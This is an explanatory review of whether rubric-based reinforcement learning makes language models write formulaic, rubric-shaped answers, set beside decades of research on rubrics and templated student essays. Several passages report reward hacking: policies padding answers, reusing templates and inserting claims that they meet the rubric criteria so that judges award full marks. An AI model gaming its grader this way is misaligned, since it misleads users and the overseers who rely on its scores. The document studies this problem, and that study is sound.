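# Whether rubric-based reinforcement learning makes language models write formulaic, rubric-shaped answers

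## Rubrics, rubric rewards and what counts as a rubric-shaped answer

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. This works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the final answer or run the code. A computer can't check medical advice or an explanation of how pseudo-labels work that way, so researchers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each task. A second language model marks every answer against the rubric, and the mark is used as the reward.

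The list is a rubric. Schools used rubrics long before language models existed, and teachers have long complained that students who learn to write from a rubric end up writing to satisfy it. Experiments can test whether language models do the same, but only once it is clear how the training works and what writing to satisfy a rubric would look like in an answer.

### Criterion by criterion, or one overall mark

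A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a piece of writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where analytic and holistic scoring are both familiar.

Suppose a pupil writes an essay arguing for a longer lunch break. A teacher who scores analytically gives up to five points each for thesis, evidence, organization and grammar. The pupil gets 5, 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 18 out of 20. A colleague who scores holistically gives the whole essay a single mark, say 3 out of 5, because it is tidy but doesn't persuade. The first teacher can tell the pupil exactly what to fix, but the second can mark the essay down for a fault that isn't in the rubric.

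Both methods have a counterpart in training. The judge, which some papers call the verifier, is the language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In additive scoring, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the weights of those the answer meets. In holistic scoring, it reads the whole answer and gives one overall score, with or without a list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a weighted sum, a single rating from 1 to 10 by a judge given the criteria, and a single rating by a judge given only the question and the answer.

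Additive scoring is usually cruder for models than in schools. A teacher can give 3 out of 5 for evidence, while most judges of model answers mark each criterion only yes or no. Chen and colleagues call these yes/no criteria "atomic", and training on them is also called checklist feedback.

Language models often write the rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues had one produce seven to twenty items per question, usually from a reference answer, and label each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Most rubrics in this research are specific to a single prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes them from fixed principles that apply to every prompt, but in practice the two overlap, because generic items such as "well-organized"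 appear in many prompt-specific rubrics.

### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, such as "How does the pH of water depend on temperature?" from the RubricHub Science dataset. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists three of the criteria for grading answers to it, with weights of 10, 9 and 4. The full rubric is longer, but these three can stand in for it in the arithmetic.

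The language model in training, called the policy, then writes several answers to the same prompt. Here are two invented examples. Answer A: "It falls as the water warms. Pure water has a pH of 7 at 25 °C and about 6.1 at 100 °C, though it stays neutral." Answer B: "The pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7. Auto-ionization is endothermic and absorbs heat. A pH value should always come with the temperature of the measurement."

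The judge goes through the criteria and returns a yes or a no for each.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says outright that pure water's pH varies with temperature, so it need not be 7 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Mentions that auto-ionization is endothermic | 9 | no | yes |
| Notes that a pH value belongs with its temperature | 4 | no | yes |
| **Rubric reward** | | 10/23 = 0.43 | 23/23 = 1.00 |

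The rubric reward in the last row is a normalized weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge outputs yes and 0 if it outputs no. Dividing by the total positive weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. Papers differ in the details, mostly in how they treat penalties.

Answer B gets full marks without stating whether the pH goes up or down. A chemist could work that out from the second sentence, but the person who asked the question probably couldn't.

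Weights can also be negative. For a HealthBench user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone, the selected criteria give 9 points for direct advice on symptoms and posture, 6 points for limiting texting and encouraging calls, and −5 for failing to say when to seek professional help. An answer that meets the first two criteria but leaves out when to seek help scores (9 + 6 − 5)/15 = 0.67. An answer that includes the posture advice and when to seek help, but omits the advice about calls, scores 9/15 = 0.60.

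Classifying criteria by what an answer must do to meet them is more useful than classifying them by whether they add or subtract points. An answer meets a presence criterion by including something and an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as an error or padding. All three pH criteria are presence criteria, even the third, which has a minus sign, because an answer avoids the penalty by adding a warning.

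The rewards now have to change the model. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, set it out, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

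Suppose the policy wrote four answers: A, B, a third that meets the first two criteria (0.83), and a fourth that meets only the first (0.43). The average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Answer B gets an advantage of +1.32, the third answer gets +0.62, and answer A and the fourth get −0.97 each. The update makes the policy more likely to write answers like B and less likely to write ones like A. If all four had scored the same, the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

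Groups in real training runs are bigger. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers for each of 64 prompts, so their judge scored 2,048 answers at every step.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, so a sentence that met a criterion gets the same credit as the heading above it and the disclaimer below it. Wang and colleagues note the same limitation, that the reward arrives after the complete answer and doesn't identify which decisions earned it. Over many samples, the credit given to useless parts should cancel out if they appear as often in bad answers as in good ones. If they appear more often in good answers, GRPO reinforces them too.

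The policy usually doesn't see the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the policy received only the user's message, while the judge also received the criteria. Bhattarai and colleagues also gave the judge, but not the policy, the source passage behind each question; they compare the judge to an examiner with an answer key. A policy trained this way can learn the criteria only through its scores, over thousands of attempts.

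Models score much higher when the rubric is in the prompt. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave their untrained models the criteria this way, a panel of stronger judges scored the answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. Without the rubric in the prompt, the models didn't score that high at any point in training.

Exceptions include RuscaRL, which shows the policy the rubric early in training and gradually takes it away, and *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), in which the policy writes its own rubric before it answers.

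### Four marks of a rubric-shaped answer

An answer is rubric-shaped when its content or layout follows the rubric's criteria more closely than the reader's request. We can't directly observe why an answer looks as it does, but we can observe four signs that it is rubric-shaped.

Material was added only to cover criteria if deleting it lowers the rubric score but loses the reader nothing. A paragraph on the merits of phone calls in an answer about neck posture would probably be an example. A judge prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the incentive: when a rubric mostly lists things to include, any extra sentence might earn one more item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an extreme case. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever," a policy trained on additive rubric rewards wrote about 10,900 characters and still failed both criteria that physicians had written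 for the case. One required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

**A fixed template reused across prompts** is visible only when comparing answers to unrelated questions, which have the same headings in the same order. Yang and colleagues found that late in ordinary rubric training, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied the structural criteria but added little content.

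**Boilerplate** is text that would fit under almost any question, such as a stock disclaimer. A **claim of compliance** is a statement that the answer has met the requirements. The clearest example comes from Wang and colleagues, who asked one of their trained policies for a physics derivation. The answer included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long, that it covered the full derivation, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it 1.000, but gave 0.648 to an answer with actual formulas from a differently trained policy.

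By the end of the first policy's run, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for language of this kind. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for mere claims, and the policy's overall score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy, which never saw a rubric, learned to mention one in the stage before reinforcement learning. In that stage, it learned to imitate complete answers by a teacher model that had the rubric and instructions to maximize the score. In the comparison run, the model instead learned from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the model's own drafts, and the search flagged 1.7%. Both runs then used the same kind of rubric reward, so the reward seems to have amplified the habit rather than created it.

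**Low variation between answers.** A policy asked the same question sixteen times may give nearly the same answer each time. A common indicator is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On science questions, Yang and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.295 late in ordinary rubric training, compared with 0.347 when they randomly dropped some of the criteria at each step. Taken alone, low variation is the weakest of the four marks, because entropy doesn't measure whether two answers make the same points, and a question with one right answer should get similar answers anyway.

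Length is a poor measure of whether an answer is rubric-shaped. Answer B above is only three sentences long, yet it follows its rubric line by line. Some of the policies that Wang and colleagues trained wrote longer answers than GPT-5, but the extra text in the ones they inspected included intermediate derivations, stated assumptions and unit checks, which a reader of a physics answer may well want.

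Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers either. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became 33% shorter. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening the medical answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness, as scored on physicians' criteria that the training had not used, so their length was not the problem.

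Being rubric-shaped is also different from being low quality. A hospital discharge letter uses the same headings for every patient, which doctors appreciate. If a rubric lists what readers need, an answer that follows it closely will serve them well, while a short, fresh, unformatted answer can be wrong. The distinction matters because many of the experiments measure quality and only some measure shape. A rubric-free comparison, in which judges choose between two answers without seeing the rubric, can show that training made answers worse but not that it made them formulaic.

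### Reward hacking, and three views of the formula

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as true quality, plus the judge's biases, plus noise. Under their definition, hacking occurs when the bias part grows during training and true quality does not. Mahmoud and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include cases where the judge correctly applies an incomplete rubric. Researchers can't measure true quality directly, so they use a stand-in, such as a stronger judge. In one medical training run by Yang and colleagues, the training judge's score climbed to 72% while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Rubric-shaped answers and reward hacking often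 appear together, but a policy can adopt a rigid template that helps its readers, or exploit a judge's mistakes without using a template.

There are three views of where formulaic answers come from. The first is that the rubric causes them, because a reward that scores each item separately, mostly for including things, teaches the policy to write answers that follow the list. The second is that explicit criteria remedy the problem, because vaguer rewards lead a policy to rely on length and formatting, while a specific list gives it a concrete target. The third is that the formula comes from elsewhere in training, such as the example answers a model imitates beforehand, and that the rubric reward at most strengthens a pattern the model already has.

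## What teaching to rubrics has done to student writing

Schools have argued over versions of all three views for decades. The argument is hard to follow because critics and defenders study different uses of a rubric. Rubrics began as a tool for markers. *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) traces them back to a 1912 scale for making teachers' judgments of compositions more objective. In the 1990s the educator Grant Wiggins argued that it was wrong to keep criteria secret from students, and more teachers began to hand out the rubric before students started writing. Critics mostly describe rubrics used to mark state tests that have consequences for pupils and schools, while defenders mostly run experiments on rubrics shared with students in classrooms where less depends on the mark.

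### The complaint

The complaint that students are taught to write to the rubric got its name from Mabry's (1999) *Writing to the Rubric*. Mabry accepted that standardizing writing tests makes scoring more reliable and schools easier to compare and rank. But she objected that "standardized writing is not good writing", because good writing demands individual expression. Newkirk (2000) complained that state tests were pulling teachers toward "prompt-and-rubric teaching", which skips both the act of composing and a human reader's response to it.

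Mabry's objection is partly about what good writing is, which no experiment could settle. Whether tests change what teachers teach is easier to check, and the usual source is George Hillocks, an English professor at the University of Chicago. For *The testing trap* (Hillocks, 2002), he interviewed more than 300 teachers and administrators in Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas, and analyzed the states' writing tests. According to *Testing the Tests*, a review of the book, he chose those five states because their tests differed widely, so he could show how each one shaped the local idea of good writing. Hillocks told Education Week (2001) that in certain states, "because of the assessment, teachers teach formulaically".

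The comparison between states is the best part of this evidence. If teachers' idea of good writing changes with the test, the test is probably influencing it. But interviews are better evidence of what teachers think they have to teach than of what pupils go on to write. The tests also differ in more than their rubrics. In a later review, *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003*, Hillocks objected to severe time limits and to topics that may not interest students, either of which could produce dull essays without any rubric.

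Harry Torrance criticizes the criteria themselves. In *Assessment as learning?* (2007), he reported on a study of post-secondary education and training, where students work with explicit objectives, explicit criteria and feedback. He warns in the subtitle that these "can come to dominate learning", and his term for the result, "criteria compliance", has remained in use. Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, summarize his worry as a shift of attention from productive learning to surface strategies. Torrance's study comes closer than Hillocks's work to blaming the rubric itself, since it covers coursework rather than a state writing test.

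Two other critics explain how the damage might happen. Royce Sadler argues that no list of criteria, however long, captures an experienced marker's judgment of a whole piece of work. He would have markers read the work first and let the relevant criteria emerge. Daisy Christodoulou argues that a rubric leads teachers and students to reproduce its items superficially, and that more original answers may then not get the recognition they deserve. Her argument closely matches the idea of a rubric-shaped answer, though Campbell and Bokhove report it in *Revitalising rubrics* in order to dispute it.

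### Five paragraphs, shells and templates

The formula Hillocks had in mind is the five-paragraph essay. The first paragraph introduces the topic, the next three make one point each, and the last sums up. Education Week explained that English teachers in the United States use the name as shorthand for dry, methodical writing.

The five-paragraph structure doesn't have to be rigid. In *The Five Paragraph Theme Teaches Beyond the Test*, Bowles recalls that one of his best high school teachers taught the class to say what they were going to say, say it, and then say what they had said. The teacher meant this as a general format to adapt to the task. According to Bowles, teachers came to treat it as a prescription as high-stakes testing spread.

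Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organization, call formulaic wording within sentences "shell". *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse* (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012) defines shell as the words that organize claims and evidence, and calls the claims and evidence themselves "meat". "The argument states that" is shell. So is an entire sentence from an essay about whether grizzly bears had lived in Labrador, in which the writer says that the argument "may seem reasonable at first glance" but contains "some logical mistakes". Nothing in that sentence is about bears, and it would fit an essay on almost anything.

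Madnani and colleagues measured how common shell is. An experienced essay scorer marked 11.6% of the words as shell in 50 essays from a graduate admissions test. The team's software tagged 14.0% of the words in the same essays, compared with between 4.2% and 5.4% in transcripts of four sets of American political debates, from Lincoln and Douglas in 1858 to Obama and McCain in 2008.

That makes shell roughly three times as common in test essays as in debates, but some of the difference comes from the task. Many essay prompts require a response to someone else's argument, which encourages phrases like "the speaker claims that". The software was also trained on essays, so it may have missed some of the shell in speech. Some shell is useful, because readers need to know whose claim they are reading.

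In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe a response template they found online for the Pearson Test of English, a language test that can affect a person's job, university place or right to live in a country. The template has about 225 fixed words and four blanks, and begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge". Its conclusion is also fixed, and says the benefits are "too great to ignore" whatever the topic is.

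The designers of such templates know what scorers look for. Samant and colleagues explain that a template supplies advanced vocabulary, plenty of linking phrases, and varied sentences with few errors, and the test taker adds the subject.

Human raters tend to give a test taker the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognize it only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays. Templates are hard to spot even with practice. Two raters who each read 4,000 responses agreed only 77% of the time on whether a response contained templated language. *Effect of memorized learning on the writing scores of Chinese IELTS test-takers* (Wray and Pegg, 2009) describes a procedure, developed for another English test with the same problem, for separating text that probably reflects a candidate's own knowledge of English from text the candidate may have memorized.

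### Whether the formula earns marks

If rubrics cause formulaic writing by rewarding it, formulaic essays should get higher marks than they deserve. The evidence for this is mixed and depends on who or what marks the essays.

Length is the most familiar example. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) note in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* that length strongly influences human judgments of quality. It is harder to say whether this is a bias, because fluent writers write more under a time limit. Length can therefore be a fair sign of skill, even though padding isn't, and a correlation between length and marks can't distinguish skill from padding.

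Les Perelman, a prominent critic of machine scoring, and his collaborators built the BABEL generator, a program that produces gibberish essays. They submitted its output to e-rater, the ETS scoring program, through a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for graduate school applicants. Samant and colleagues list gibberish, repeated passages, and topical keywords among the known ways of gaming automated scoring.

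ETS researchers later developed a warning flag in e-rater for essays that resemble BABEL's. Perelman criticized a separate ETS experiment, published the year he built BABEL, for replacing only 5% of the words in essays with longer, rarer ones, which raised the scores modestly. This dispute is about the weaknesses of one scoring program and offers little evidence of how a rubric affects someone who is trying to write well.

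The best evidence goes against the complaint that shell language inflates essay marks. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) tested a shell detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays and checked its output against the opinions of two scoring experts. They then used the detector to choose essays for rescoring, which should have exposed any inflation of the original marks by shell language. They found no evidence of it. The rescored essays did get lower marks than before, but they attributed this to general leniency in the original scoring.

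Memorized text can even lower a score. *A Few More E-Rater Notes*, a blog post by TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS on coaching schools in mainland China that have students memorize large chunks of text. ETS suggests that human raters who recognize such text may give it a relatively low score, which might explain why human and machine scores differ more for essays from there. Newer scoring software may also be harder to game. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports tests of a scoring system built on a language model, in which padding made little difference to the score and duplicated passages lowered it.

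Test takers probably keep writing to a formula partly because they get a single mark for the whole essay and can't tell which sentences earned it. Someone who memorizes a template and passes will credit the template and recommend it to friends. GRPO has a similar problem with assigning credit. A formula is also a safe choice for a nervous writer with half an hour. Both explanations could hold even if the scoring criteria don't reward the formula.

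### Experiments that give students the rubric

Heidi Andrade, who used to publish as Goodrich Andrade, has long argued that a good rubric helps students write. Goodrich Andrade (2000) wanted rubrics to describe problems that students would recognize in their own drafts, such as using the same words over and over, because she thought labels like "boring" or "poorly organized" were too vague to help.

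Andrade tested instructional rubrics with eighth graders in *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (2001). All the students wrote the same three essays, about a month apart, but only one group got a rubric for each. On average, that group scored higher only on the second essay. In a questionnaire at the end, its members also tended to name more of the criteria used to grade them. The rubrics had taught them the criteria, but that didn't reliably raise their scores. According to Jonsson and colleagues, Andrade thought that the first rubric wasn't written in language the students could easily use, and that the different kinds of essay may have required different skills.

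Later experiments added more teaching. In one from 2008, Andrade and her co-authors had elementary school pupils use a colored pencil to underline a key phrase in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion". The pupils then underlined or circled the place in their draft where they had met that requirement. If they couldn't find one, they wrote themselves a reminder for the final version.

The study is a very clear case of teaching to the rubric, and the pupils' marks rose a lot. Jonsson and colleagues list its effect sizes as 0.66, 0.86 and 0.99, where an effect size is the difference between the two groups' average marks, measured in standard deviations. By the convention these researchers use, anything above 0.4 is large.

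Panadero and colleagues combined 54 effect sizes from 21 studies of this kind. The average effect on academic performance was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.83. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so Panadero and colleagues also calculated corrected averages of 0.45 if the bias is moderate and 0.33 if it is severe. They think 0.45 is more likely. Their abstract prints the interval from 0.31 to 0.83 beside 0.45, but it belongs to the uncorrected 0.57. Twelve of the studies had tested both groups beforehand, and in those the students with rubrics improved by 0.38 more than the others.

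These are good results for an inexpensive intervention, but they vary widely. Panadero and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could fall between −0.56 and 1.70. If true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they found, roughly one in six rubric interventions would lower performance, even at the uncorrected average.

Jonsson and colleagues went back to the 15 best studies to see why some uses of rubrics succeed and others fail. They report effects from −0.51 to 1.62 in the text, but the lowest value in their table is −0.25. Nine of the table's 40 effects are negative. In the successful studies, teachers usually explained the rubric and how to use it, and students wrote a draft, got feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised. Just posting a rubric in an online forum did not help.

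In one of the failures, fourth graders had to explain whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. Their rubric asked for science words, a number of details, all the parts of an answer, and an answer that made sense. The effects were −0.07 and −0.05. A pupil could work through that list carefully and still know nothing about dissolving. Jonsson and colleagues explain a similar result with older students the same way, saying that the rubric covered the structure of a science answer but not its scientific content.

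Campbell and Bokhove, drawing on the assessment researcher Susan Brookhart, recommend avoiding surface criteria. They would replace "Has three sources" with "Uses a variety of relevant, credible sources", and "Write five paragraphs" with "Write a compelling thesis". There is little evidence for this advice, though it sounds sensible. Panadero and colleagues found no significant link between the number of criteria or performance levels in a rubric and its effect. Brookhart's own review found no link between a rubric's type or quality and how well students did.

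### Both sides predict higher marks

In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 93 passages from 27 publications that criticized rubrics. With a few exceptions, they judged the evidence for the criticisms to be "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed that rubrics are only for high-stakes tests and final grades.

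Thomas (2013) attacks rubrics and five-paragraph essays together, and opens his case against rubrics with the education writer Alfie Kohn's story about a Michigan teacher who began "resisting the rubric temptation". ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* cites Hillocks and Mabry as solid evidence that high-stakes testing harms reading and writing instruction. But it then turns immediately to multiple-choice exams, in which students don't write anything.

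Panadero and Jonsson also offer counterarguments, which Campbell and Bokhove summarize. They agree that high-stakes assessment can lead to teaching to the test, but they blame the stakes and not the rubric. They also think the research tends to show students using rubrics to understand what is expected, manage their own learning and produce better work, which is the opposite of criteria compliance.

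The defenders of rubrics are right that the critics have little data, but the defenders' data don't answer the criticism either. Torrance worries that students learn to comply with criteria. Whether he or Andrade is right, students who have the rubric should score higher when someone marks them against it. Panadero and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are used to judge whether students have improved, and that this may strengthen the measured effect. Their meta-analysis covers marks, self-regulated learning and students' confidence in their own ability, but not whether the essays became more alike or whether a reader without the rubric would prefer them.

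Better self-regulation would suggest that students are doing more than complying with a rubric, but the evidence on it comes from only five studies. The average effect is 0.23, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.60, so it may well be zero. It would also be reassuring to have these conclusions from a separate team, since Panadero and Jonsson both worked on the review, the meta-analysis and the 2025 follow-up, and one of the seven successful studies in the follow-up is Panadero's.

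Research offers decent evidence that rubrics raise students' marks on the rubric's criteria, but almost none for or against the claim that they make writing formulaic.

### The rubric, the stakes and the template

In this literature, three possible causes of formulaic writing often appear together: a rubric that lists what earns marks, stakes that give students a reason to care more about marks than about readers, and a ready-made template from a teacher, coaching school or website. American state tests usually involve all three, so observing classrooms that prepare for them can't show which one matters.

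Each cause may also lead to the next. In Hillocks's account, the state introduces a test, the test puts pressure on teachers, teachers settle on a structure that seems safe, and pupils use it. Removing any one cause might then be enough to prevent the formulaic writing. Sometimes two of the causes, the rubric and the template, are the same thing, as when a criterion reads "Write five paragraphs".

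To separate them, researchers need to change one and hold the others still.

| What changes | What stays the same | Cause it tests | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether students see the rubric | Task, teaching, stakes | Rubric | Andrade's 2001 experiment, which compared marks and not how formulaic the essays were |
| Whether the mark counts for anything | Task, teaching, rubric | Stakes | None of the studies above |
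| Whether students learn a template | Task, rubric, stakes | Template | GRE essays by test takers with different coaching |
| How strictly scorers treat templates | Task, stakes | Scoring | Pearson's template detector |

The empty row is a problem for Panadero and Jonsson, whose main defence of rubrics is that the stakes are to blame. They may be right, but their claim needs the same kind of evidence they ask of the critics. Researchers could test it simply by giving two groups the same lesson and rubric, and telling only one group that the mark goes on their record.

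The GRE offers a rough natural experiment on template writing, because all test takers face the same kind of task and the same scoring, and most of them care about getting a good score. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, from TOEFL Resources, quotes an ETS study in which raters found shell text and wording copied from the question "prevalent" in essays from China, where coaching schools teach memorized text. Many of these essays ran to three paragraphs and had few ideas. Since the rubric is the same for every group, it can't explain the difference between them. Coaching might, but so might the difficulty of writing in a second language. To separate the two, an experiment would have to compare coached and uncoached students with the same level of English.

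Pearson's experience is the best evidence that changing the scoring changes the writing. When Samant and colleagues released their first template detector, it caught many essays, and then steadily fewer as test takers switched to new templates, after influencers and forums spread the word that "the algorithm had changed". With each new release, detections jumped and then declined again. Pearson keeps the rates secret, so nobody outside can tell how large the swings were.

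The advice eventually improved. Online videos increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that test takers have to address the question and fill the blanks with more than single words. This is a modest success for better scoring, although it came only after test takers had tried easier options.

A full experiment would test every combination of the three causes (rubric or no rubric, high or low stakes, template or no template), which would require eight groups of students. It would also need better outcome measures than marks. Software could measure how much of each essay is shell and how similar the essays in each group are, and readers who had never seen the rubric could choose the better essay from each pair. Schools would find this hard to arrange, partly because half the students would have to take a high-stakes test for the sake of research.

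## The view that rubric rewards produce rubric-shaped answers

Language models are easier to experiment on than pupils. A researcher can add one sentence to an answer, run the judge again and see how much the reward changes. This is useful for testing the view that rubrics cause formulaic answers, because the case for it starts from what the reward pays for. No single paper makes the whole case, but several together supply four premises:

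1. A rubric is a proxy for the quality of an answer.
2. Additive scoring pays a fixed price for each criterion, however hard it is to meet.
3. Most of the weight is on criteria that an answer meets by including something.
4. Some criteria recur across prompts, so one template earns reward on all of them.

If all four hold, the easiest way for a model to get a high reward is to write a long answer in a standard layout that mentions whatever rubrics tend to list. All four are plausible, but some are much better supported than others.

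### A rubric is a proxy

A rubric score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for answer quality, which is harder to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues grant that a rubric gives clearer guidance than a single overall rating, but they argue that the policy still learns to pass the rubric as one particular judge applies it, rather than to give good answers. Yang and colleagues add that the criteria for a prompt never change during training, so a shortcut that works early keeps earning reward until the end.

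Shan and Shao describe the result as meeting the letter of the criteria while violating their spirit. They trace it to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model judges answers against a fixed set of written principles. Too much training on those judgments led to boilerplate and overly harsh replies.

Constitutional AI produced boilerplate without writing a separate checklist for each prompt, so that example gives the view limited support. Any practical reward for open-ended writing is a proxy for quality, including a single overall mark or a model's prediction of what people will prefer. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on learned reward models, without rubrics, in which true quality rose and then fell as training continued. The premise is true, but it implies that training hard against any imperfect reward will cause problems. Blaming rubrics in particular requires a further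 claim about how they turn an answer into a score.

### A fixed price for each criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supplies that claim. Suppose the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and all the weights are positive. Under additive scoring, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by ten percentage points adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight to the expected reward, however hard $p_i$ was to raise. The paper compares a correct triage decision (how urgently a patient needs care) with a reminder to stay hydrated. With equal weights, the two earn the same reward, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy doesn't reliably have, while the reminder is very easy to add.

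Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 0.1 each, and one of them is whether the policy gets the key decision right. If the policy goes from getting it right 30% of the time to 50%, its expected score rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If it instead adds two reminders that it used to leave out, and each satisfies its criterion 90% of the time, its expected score rises by 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, nine times as much. Even getting the decision right every time would add only 0.07, less than the 0.09 from a single reminder.

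Weights could correct this, but they would have to be very unequal. The key decision would need as much weight as the other nine criteria combined for its improvement from 30% to 50% to count as much as the two reminders. The weights in at least one real rubric are much more even. A training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, while stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has already said, earns 8.

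GRPO weakens this argument because it compares answers only within a group. Yang and colleagues note that a criterion provides a training signal only if its verdicts vary within that group. A yes/no verdict with pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for the key decision at 30% and 0.09 for a reminder at 90%. Once the reminders are common, the key decision accounts for more of the difference between answers than either reminder does. The incentive to satisfy easy criteria should therefore fade as the policy learns to satisfy them.

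This is a good objection, but the problem remains because nothing in the reward makes the policy drop the reminders once it has learned them. The medical rubrics that Yang and colleagues used also average about 30 criteria, so the policy may take a long time to run out of easy ones.

The price isn't strictly fixed either. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, because judges recognize some criteria more reliably than others. They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score the judge gives when an answer truly meets it, minus the average score when the answer doesn't. The effective price of a criterion is its weight times its gain:

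$$\text{price}_k = w_k\,(m_k - u_k)$$

Here $m_k$ and $u_k$ are those two averages. A perfect yes/no judge would have a gain of 1 on every criterion. For the judge that Fan and colleagues tested, the gain averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37, so it varied a lot between criteria.

In the example above, suppose the judge recognizes reminders perfectly but accepts 80% of correct decisions and 40% of wrong ones. The gain on the key decision is then 0.4, and improving from 30% to 50% adds only 0.008. A judge that was more accurate on decisions than on reminders would shift the comparison the other way. Fan and colleagues don't report whether gain correlates with difficulty, so their finding shows that the reward for meeting a criterion isn't fixed, but doesn't settle which side this helps. Uneven gains aren't always harmful. When they used true labels to give every criterion the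 same gain, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset.

Some systems also do more than add up the scores for each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that a weighted sum lets extra criteria make up for failures on essential ones. Its method sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a flat sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist, and it adjusts each criterion's score according to the criteria it depends on. For example, an explanation of what a scan might show could lose credit if the answer never recommended the scan. The argument that each criterion earns a fixed number of points applies to the plain weighted sum, which is still the most common choice.

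### Mostly for including things

Criteria that are easy to satisfy would do less harm if other criteria penalized padding and mistakes. To check how often criteria do this, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, from the rubrics for 500 medical prompts, by what the judge should look for. They did the same for HealthBench.

| What the criterion checks | Type | Medical training rubrics, % of weight | HealthBench, % of weight |
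|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific assertion | Presence | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Lists particular items | Presence | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| Has a certain style or format | Presence | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Contains no errors | Absence | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Leaves something out | Absence | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| **All presence criteria** | | **90.2** | **76.1** |
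| **All absence criteria** | | **8.6** | **22.5** |

The remaining 1% or so didn't fit either type. With these weights, an answer could fail every absence criterion in the training rubrics and still score about 0.9.

Mahmoud and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the imbalance. A rubric writer can list the facts, disclaimers and headings that a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer might be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false.

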